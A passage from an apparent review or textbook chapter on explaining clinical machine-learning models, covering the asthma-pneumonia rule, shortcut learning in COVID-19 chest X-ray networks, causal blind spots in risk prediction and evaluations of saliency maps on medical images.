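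A direct query changes the model's input, not the patient, as with the creatinine entry earlier. With glucose held at 130, changing the breakfast entry from 100 g to 20 g raises the model's estimate from 0.04% to 99%, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

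## Case reports of clinical models that learned the wrong relation

Martin and Haufe knew the scores for breakfast were misleading because they had written the equation themselves. Hospital records come with no such equation, so someone has to notice when a model has learned a relation that could mislead its users. Researchers have described two cases in detail. Readable rules revealed the problem in the first, and saliency maps helped to find it in the second.

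### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program, which wrote its model as readable rules, produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

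Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for anyone with pneumonia. According to the abstract of the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors told the researchers that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

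Some invented numbers show how the pattern arises. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, and 5% would die with it. If doctors send nine out of ten of them to intensive care, 6.5% die, compared with 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma. A model trained on these records will estimate a 6.5% risk of death for a patient with asthma, which is correct as long as doctors keep treating such patients the same way. But the hospital wants to use the model to decide who can stay at home, where this patient's risk is at least 20%.

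asthma → intensive care → survival, and also asthma → death

In the vasopressor example, the severity of the sepsis influenced both the dose and the outcome. In the asthma example, asthma affects the outcome partly through the treatment it leads to, and the benefit of that treatment outweighs the direct harm of asthma. None of the 46 inputs in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed records intensive care, so a model trained on it can't separate the effect of treatment from the direct effect of asthma.

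The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, so a network might have rated them as low-risk and led doctors to send them home.

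Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, because the rule-based program had. The 2017 slides use the word "probably". Neither source reports a test, although switching the asthma entry from yes to no for a few patients would have shown whether the networks had learned the pattern.

### What a chart or a distilled tree would have shown

Suppose a network had learned the two risks above and used no other input. Its average prediction would be 10.55%. For a patient with asthma, a SHAP chart with a population reference would show a bar of about −4 percentage points for asthma, which is faithful to the network. For a patient without asthma, the bar would be +0.45 points and easy to overlook. A reviewer would have to look at patients with asthma, or at a plot of everyone's scores, to see the pattern. In a real network, wheezing and chronic lung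 disease carry some of the same information as asthma, so SHAP might spread the credit over several shorter bars.

A distilled tree might leave out asthma, because a tree with three levels of conditions has at most seven splits and stronger predictors could use all seven. In the readable model that Caruana and colleagues later built, very low diastolic blood pressure or a very high fever could add one point to the log-odds of death, multiplying the odds by 2.7. If the tree did split on asthma, the reader would see the same rule that the project's researchers saw in the 1990s.

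### Why the readable model needed doctors too

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. The model has one term for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was no less accurate than the others on these data.

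A reviewer can check all 56 terms by plotting each as its own graph. The graph for asthma slopes downwards from "no" to "yes". To repair the model, an expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change requires retraining. Retraining without asthma could be worse because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, the graphs for correlated inputs would change, and the graph for wheezing might then show part of the same pattern.

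People without medical training might doubt the asthma graph, but several others are harder to judge. The model also predicts lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, and want further investigation before anyone edits the terms. Predicted risk is also lower when blood urea nitrogen is zero. The dataset uses zero for tests that nobody ordered, probably because the patient looked well. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67, which could reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, or could be noise.

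Someone who knows how hospitals work has to sort these out. Researchers can't get the corrected value for asthma from the data either, and to measure it they would have to withhold intensive care from patients who need it.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which for patients with asthma includes intensive care.

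### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The asthma case is evidence for readable models, but it did not involve saliency maps or any other explanation made after the fact. The best-known case that did comes from the first year of the pandemic, when many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks had learned something else. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that most groups had published instructions for building their networks instead of the networks themselves, so the researchers built a representative network and hundreds of variants.

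Their first dataset copied the usual recipe. It had 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 X-rays without it from a single hospital in the United States. Every positive image therefore came from one source and every negative image from another:

lettering and framing of the image ← source of the image → COVID-19 label

Any consistent difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly. In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and says it lets a network learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

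The networks did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. If they measured the loss from 0.5, a network that began near 1.0 would have fallen to about 0.75.

DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on the Spanish data to do better, because its positive and negative images came from the same region. But these networks also did well on images from their own sources and badly on images from other sources. The negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals in a different period.

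The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. It also occurred with simpler networks and with a network that predicted only COVID-19 instead of 15 conditions at once. They also checked whether the Spanish positives were harder to identify, since a patient can have a positive laboratory test and a normal X-ray. The drop remained when they counted as positive only the images on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

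### What the saliency maps added

The researchers made the saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources, or arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. For one patient with COVID-19, the map was brightest in the bottom corners of the X-ray. For another, it highlighted only the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

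The researchers also used a method that did not depend on attribution. They trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the borders of the image. Together, the changes reliably reversed the original networks' predictions, but this doesn't show how much each change contributed.

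The most direct test was to edit the images by hand. When the researchers exchanged the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (13.85 in log-odds) and fell about 280-fold for the positive one (5.63 in log-odds). The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, but they show that the marker and the position of the shoulders can change the prediction.

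The researchers used the maps to choose which areas to edit. With integrated gradients and its variants, a pixel gets a nonzero score only if the network responds to it somewhere between the reference and the image. If a side marker is bright in the map, that is therefore good evidence that the network uses it. A dark area is much weaker evidence that the network ignores it, as the impossibility theorem showed, although DeGrave and colleagues write that the method also provably gives importance to important pixels.

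### What the maps could not settle

A bright patch on a lung shows where the network responded, but not whether it responded to inflammation or to a difference in exposure between the two sources. Other shortcuts have no obvious location for a heat map to highlight. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, even on images from new hospitals. If more men than women in a dataset have COVID-19, a network can use sex as a shortcut.

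The maps also can't measure how much of a network's accuracy comes from shortcuts. Testing at other hospitals gives a minimum for that share, since the half of the performance that disappeared there probably came from features of the original sources. Some of the remaining performance may also rest on shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in each. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure the share.

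Janizek told the Allen School that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. The researchers also suspected a shortcut before they made the first map, because of where the images came from. The case is therefore good evidence for attribution as a debugging tool for developers who have thousands of images and can edit them. It provides little evidence about its use by a doctor who sees one map beside one X-ray, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

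### How common such failures are

Case reports are respected in medicine. Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, notes that doctors discovered Kawasaki disease and takotsubo cardiomyopathy from a small number of patients. To find out how often something happens, however, researchers need a sample of cases that they did not choose for being unusual.

Neither of these cases provides one. The asthma rule comes from a single project, and people retell it because it is striking. The hundreds of COVID-19 networks were variants of one design trained on the same few image collections, so they are closer to one case repeated many times than to a survey of published models.

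*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes a little closer to showing how common shortcuts are. It used networks trained to tell positive from negative images by one property alone, such as sharpness. If such a network does better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. Of four COVID-19 datasets, the one assembled by computer scientists contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while the three curated by medical professionals did not. Four datasets are too few to estimate a rate, and a dataset without these shortcuts may contain others.

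There is also no report that either failure harmed a patient. The pneumonia project never used its networks for patient care. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose the disease with a laboratory test. One of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

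### Reading a risk as advice on treatment

The asthma case belongs to a wider group of errors. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know the risk with the drug and the risk without it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary prediction models often give neither, because some patients in the training data had already received the treatment. It describes "causal blind spots" in three common ways of handling these treated patients.

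| What developers do with the treatment | Example | Why the predicted risk can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use it as an input | Blood pressure drugs in PREDICT, a heart disease model from New Zealand | Doctors prescribe the drugs to people who already have a higher risk |
| Train only on patients who received it | Heart surgery in EuroSCORE, which predicts death after an operation | Patients whom surgeons turned down may differ from those they operated on |
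| Ignore it | Statins in QRISK3, a British heart disease model | Some patients had a low risk because they started statins later |

The PREDICT model illustrates the first error. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120, it predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes the entry for the drugs to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. An attribution chart could accurately show that the drugs raise the model's estimate, and she might conclude that she should stop taking them. The estimate is probably higher with the drugs because people who take them have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome.

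Training only on people who don't take the drugs would not help, because the model would learn from people healthy enough not to need them and would again give about 11%. Developers often restrict their data by treatment status. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for patients treated with a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received this treatment, although the stated main aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

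A British study of more than 17 million adults fitted a regression for death from COVID-19, and smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed part of the harm from smoking to lung disease. Although the researchers had warned against a causal reading, policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk, according to van Geloven and colleagues. The regression's coefficients were published, but being able to read them did not prevent the mistake.

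Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, trace such mistakes to a confusion between three aims: describing patterns in data, predicting an outcome for a new patient, and explaining what causes that outcome. They place SHAP and similar methods under description, along with the coefficients of readable models. SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg makes a similar point with Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which warns that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

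To show what can go wrong, Carriero and colleagues simulated patients with known causes of kidney disease and trained boosted trees to diagnose it. The model was sound, with an AUC of 0.80 and predicted risks that matched the actual rates. Its SHAP chart was misleading on three of the four inputs:

- Insulin ranked first, although it had no effect on the kidneys. It stood in for diabetes, which the model did not include.
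- Smoking ranked last, although it was a cause. It acted through high blood pressure, which the model already knew.
- Older age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the true one, because the data covered only hospital patients and admission was a collider.

A doctor who treated the chart as advice might stop a patient's insulin, and a kidney specialist who used it to check the model might reject a model that predicts well.

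To make treatment decisions, doctors need a separate estimate for each treatment option, which van Geloven and colleagues call prediction under interventions. Randomised trials allow this most directly, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary records must also collect the variables that influenced who got the treatment, count time from the decision, and assume that they have missed no important confounder. A better chart of an ordinary model does not meet any of these requirements.

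### Explanation or validation as a reason for trust

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that people find it hard not to read an explanation causally, so a chart that fits a doctor's beliefs can create misplaced trust, and one that conflicts with medical knowledge can lead doctors to dismiss a good model. It concludes that trust should come instead from validation, which compares predictions with outcomes, and from impact studies, which measure whether decisions improve when doctors use the model. *OASIS +*, a paper on predicting deaths in intensive care, likewise argues that hospitals should judge models by the same standard as medicines, which is whether patients do better in a trial.

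The simulated kidney model supports this view, but the asthma case is a serious problem for it. Validation compares predictions with outcomes under usual care, where patients with asthma did die less often. The model would therefore pass on new patients, including those at any other hospital that sends people with asthma to intensive care, and its estimate would become wrong only once doctors acted on it.

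An impact study could catch the error at that point, but patients in the study would be harmed. The pneumonia researchers were planning a clinical trial and considered the networks too risky to include. A trial could also miss the problem. In the invented example, sending every patient with asthma home would raise their risk of death from 6.5% to 20%. Since they are 10% of all patients, this would raise overall mortality by 1.35 percentage points. If mortality among the other 90% fell by 1.5 points, perhaps because fewer of them caught infections in hospital, the two effects would cancel out and the trial would show no difference in overall mortality.

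Someone who had read the model's terms beforehand would have known to report results for patients with asthma separately, or would have repaired the model first. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar argument about models that read X-rays. Testing at other hospitals exposed the problem before any saliency map did, but a network whose shortcuts work at every hospital would pass that test, so DeGrave and colleagues want explanations to be required before clinical use.

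Inspection has limits, however, because reviewers mostly question relations that look odd. Dillon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of subscription renewals. SHAP showed that customers who reported more software bugs were more likely to renew, which anyone would question. It also suggested that advertising increased renewals, which sounds sensible, but advertising had no effect in the simulation. A SHAP chart for a clinical model in which flu vaccination lowered the risk of death would probably pass review too, even if the real reason was that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

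Inspection can therefore justify holding back a model that doesn't look sensible, but it is a poor reason to trust one that does. It works best before a trial, with reviewers who know how the hospital treated the patients in the data and developers who can still change the model. A doctor on the ward who sees one patient's attribution chart usually can't find out why asthma has a negative bar, and can't repair the model.

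## Controlled tests of saliency maps on medical images

The maps of the COVID-19 networks were useful partly because the researchers already suspected a shortcut and could edit X-rays to confirm it. Other researchers have tested how far saliency maps can be trusted without a prior suspicion or a way to check it, mostly using four designs.

| Test | What researchers do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
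| Weight randomisation | Replace the network's weights with random numbers and redraw the map | Whether the map depends on what the network learned |
| Localisation | Compare the map with an expert's outline of the disease | Whether the map agrees with the expert |
| Deletion | Remove the highlighted pixels and run the network again | Whether the network's output depends on those pixels |
| Planted shortcut | Train a network on images with an artificial marker | Whether the map reveals a reliance that the researchers know about |

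A map can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency map after each step. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes when they are replaced can't describe what the network learned.

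Their networks classified everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed along with the weights. Maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values while passing back through the network, hardly changed. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop scores by the Grad-CAM scores, also hardly changed. Both sets of maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

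The signs of the integrated gradients scores became random almost at once, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. With a black reference, each score scales with the pixel's brightness, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. On a chest X-ray, the ribs and the edge of the heart could also remain visible.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), using 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were less alike than its maps for two different patients. The last column of the table compares each method's localisation with that of a single picture used for every patient.

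| Method | Weight test, pneumothorax | Weight test, pneumonia | Locates disease better than a fixed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | No |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) | Fail | Pass | No |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | No |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail | Pass | No |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | No |
| Guided Backprop | Pass | Pass | No |
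| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | No |
| XRAI (scores whole regions, using integrated gradients) | Fail | Fail | Yes |

Guided Backprop passed on both sets of X-rays, although it had failed on everyday images. The plain gradient had passed on everyday images but failed on the pneumothorax X-rays. Part of the difference may come from the pass mark, which Arun and colleagues chose themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed. Developers therefore can't rely on a published pass and would have to repeat the test on their own network.

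The test is also easy to pass. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Grad-CAM passed on both. On the transformer, however, its measurements of how strongly the network concentrated on the chest correlated poorly with those from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while the LIME and SHAP measurements correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

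### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In the simplest localisation test, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the expert's outline. Other versions measure how well the whole highlighted area matches the outline. Arun and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a map covers more of the outlined pixels and fewer others. The fixed picture they used for comparison was the average of all the outlines in the data used to develop the networks.

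| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed picture matched the outlines better than seven of the eight methods without using the patient's X-ray, because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the image. XRAI, the only method to beat it, failed the weight test on both datasets because its maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate disease, which requires outlines that most hospitals would have to pay radiologists to draw.

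A 2022 benchmark compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others marked the same findings to provide a human score. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues note in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) that Grad-CAM did better than the other six methods, but that all seven differed significantly from the radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower.

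The maps did worst on small findings and on long or irregular ones. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices very accurately, with an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. One likely reason is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, in which each cell was more than 140 pixels wide and high. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung).

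Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of these findings to test networks they had trained on X-rays from a different hospital. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map hit the finding 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart, which is big and always in about the same place, 96% of the time. In X-rays from Hanoi, they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time.

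The methods also disagree with one another. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) found consistently low agreement between LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays, and all three often missed the areas that radiologists had marked. Sigut and colleagues found similar disagreement when they applied nine methods to 20 networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from retinal photographs. Doctors usually look for an enlarged cup at the centre of the optic disc, but the maps often gave most weight to the background or to the sectors of the disc nearest the nose and the temple.

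### Did the map miss, or the model?

Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the air around the lung. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A faithful map of such a network would highlight the tube and count as a miss. A developer who blamed the map would keep a network that may fail on patients who need the diagnosis because they have not yet had a tube.

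A heat map that highlights the tumour is just as ambiguous as one that misses it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a set of brain tumour scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A network could rely on those parts while its heat map highlighted the tumour.

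*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) measured saliency maps' agreement with radiologists separately from their agreement with the network. It used occlusion on a 16 by 16 grid to find which areas affected the network's output, then compared maps from several methods with those results and with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. One method fitted the boxes better when the scoring was lenient, but it matched the network's behaviour less well in every training run of all three networks. Developers who chose that method for its overlap with the boxes would therefore get a more convincing but less faithful map.

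The maps still have some value. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed three tests, two of overlap and one of occlusion, while every model that takes both text and images as input failed at least one.

### Mammograms of dense breasts

To find out whether the map or the model is at fault, researchers have to measure the model without using the map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) did this for mammograms. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. Jaheen tested whether saliency maps also work less well in dense breasts, using three convolutional networks and 1,345 mammograms with cancer from 751 patients. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of non-dense breasts.

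Hit rates depend partly on luck, because a random point is more likely to land on a large lesion in a small breast. In these data a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so luck does not explain the gap. Jaheen also used a score that corrects for the size of the lesion:

score = log₂ (saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast)

A uniform map scores 0, and each additional point, called a bit, doubles the ratio. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. If a lesion of that size received 5% of the saliency, its pixels would average about four times the saliency of pixels elsewhere, and the map would score 2 bits. If the lesion covered 5% of the breast, the same share of saliency would score 0.

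The table gives the score for dense breasts minus the score for other breasts, so negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Score in bits | Score in bits, comparing similar cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Much of the gap came from differences in the type of cancer. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny specks of calcium), compared with 32% in other breasts. Maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid masses, so the lesion-to-background ratio was less than a third as high. The last column adjusts for lesion type and size and for other differences between the images.

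Whether to adjust for lesion type is a causal question. Dense tissue may hide masses, so that the cancers radiologists find there are more often calcifications. Lesion type would then be one way density worsens the map, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect Jaheen wanted to measure. Adjusting only for breast size, image angle and an indicator of which scanner was used left a gap of −0.51 bits for Grad-CAM. Whether or not lesion type should be adjusted for, patients with dense breasts received worse maps, because the unadjusted columns describe the maps they actually got.

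Jaheen then ran three checks on the cause. One used a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves the small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. All three saliency methods showed a larger gap than this map did, but only the difference for occlusion remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Another check found no gap in maps from networks with random weights, so the gap in the saliency maps came from something the networks had learned.

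In the most informative check, which didn't use saliency maps, Jaheen filled in the lesion with the surrounding tissue and measured how far the network's score for cancer fell, compared with filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. The drop was 0.34 log-odds smaller in dense breasts. The networks therefore relied less on the cancer in those patients, and a faithful map should have given it less weight. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. Some of the maps' apparent failures therefore accurately reflected weaker networks.

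The remaining gap for occlusion is uncertain, because it came mostly from one of the three networks and was no longer significant when Jaheen let the effect of lesion type differ between methods. The study also used digitised film mammograms of lesions that radiologists had already found, so it included no cancers completely hidden by dense tissue, where a good map would help most.

### How deletion tests can mislead

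A deletion test removes the patches of an image in order of their importance on the saliency map, highest first, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, which is roughly the average confidence across all steps, so lower is better. Deleting patches in random order provides a baseline.

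The difficulty is choosing what to put in place of a deleted patch. A black square on a breast scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may lose confidence because of the square instead of the missing tissue. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice matters, using 116 breast MRI scans and a transformer that sorts them into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches by replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch. HiResCAM is the variant of Grad-CAM described earlier, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights the transformer gives to each patch.

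| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black squares, deleting the patches Grad-CAM ranked highest did only slightly more damage than deleting random ones, a difference of 0.008. Random deletion scored 0.355, which left a map little room to do better, because the three diagnoses would average one third if the network gave the same answer for every scan. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random deletion by 0.176. HiResCAM looked useless with black squares but clearly better than chance with attention masking, although the network and the maps were the same.

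Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which works only on transformers. Replacing deleted areas with the darkest value in the scan gave almost as wide a gap between Grad-CAM and random deletion (0.153), so extreme replacement values seem to cause much of the problem. The black and white values they used were far outside the brightness range of any test scan. The network was correct on only 57% of scans, and the methods could rank differently on a more accurate network.

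To address this problem, Jaheen filled in deleted pixels from their neighbours, and found that removing the most salient pixels lowered the network's score more than removing the least salient ones in 94% to 99% of mammograms. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does not treat deletion tests as a measure of faithfulness, because replacing pixels easily distorts the subtle patterns that its medical classifiers detect.

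### Finding the right slice of a 3D scan

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of images, so a saliency map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right area within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared two networks on this task. One was a 3D ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with Grad-CAM maps. The other was a transformer that analyses each slice separately and then weighs the slices against each other. Its maps show the attention weights for each slice and for each patch within a slice. A radiologist rated 50 maps per network for each kind of scan, without knowing which network had produced them.

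| Scan | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: core of the lesion | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: core of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Lung CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Total of 150 | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The ResNet detected breast cancer with an AUC of 0.91, but none of its maps pointed to the core of a tumour. Its AUC on the knee scans was only 0.69, so it may have learned little about torn cartilage that a map could show. The transformer was more accurate on all three kinds of scan, significantly so on breast and knee, but its maps still missed the core of the lesion in 93 of 150 cases, including nearly all the knee scans.

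The two sets of maps came from different networks and different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the method. The ratings came from a single radiologist and measure localisation rather than faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues provide some relevant evidence on faithfulness from their breast MRI network, a newer version of the same transformer. With attention masking, its attention maps scored 0.407 on the deletion test, better than random deletion (0.512) but worse than Grad-CAM on the same network (0.336).

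Attention maps are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they are the same whichever diagnosis the doctor asks about. When Poolpol and colleagues removed Grad-CAM's advantage by averaging its maps for all three diagnoses, its score worsened to 0.475. An attention map may therefore show which areas a transformer focused on, but not why it chose "malignant" over "benign".

### Planting a shortcut

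In all of these tests, the researchers had to infer what the network relied on, but they can decide this in advance by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of children's hands, from which a network estimates bone maturity. They added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty and trained a network on the altered dataset. To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other children's X-rays and required that it change the prediction to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. For a network trained without the shortcut, the figure had to be below 10%.

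They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a visual similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network that relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Knee X-rays, network that relies on the tag | Knee X-rays, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
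| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag for the network that relied on it, and only somewhat less for the network that hardly reacted to it. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad gave almost the same result for both networks. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound network. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

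A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at maps of images without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such maps would not alert the developer to the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, and reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a network uses a shortcut, even one nobody has identified. The two findings are compatible if a program can detect statistical differences between maps that a person would overlook. In another experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, judged networks that identify dog breeds. SmoothGrad maps did not lead them to reject a network with a planted shortcut, even when the researchers had told them which shortcuts to look for.

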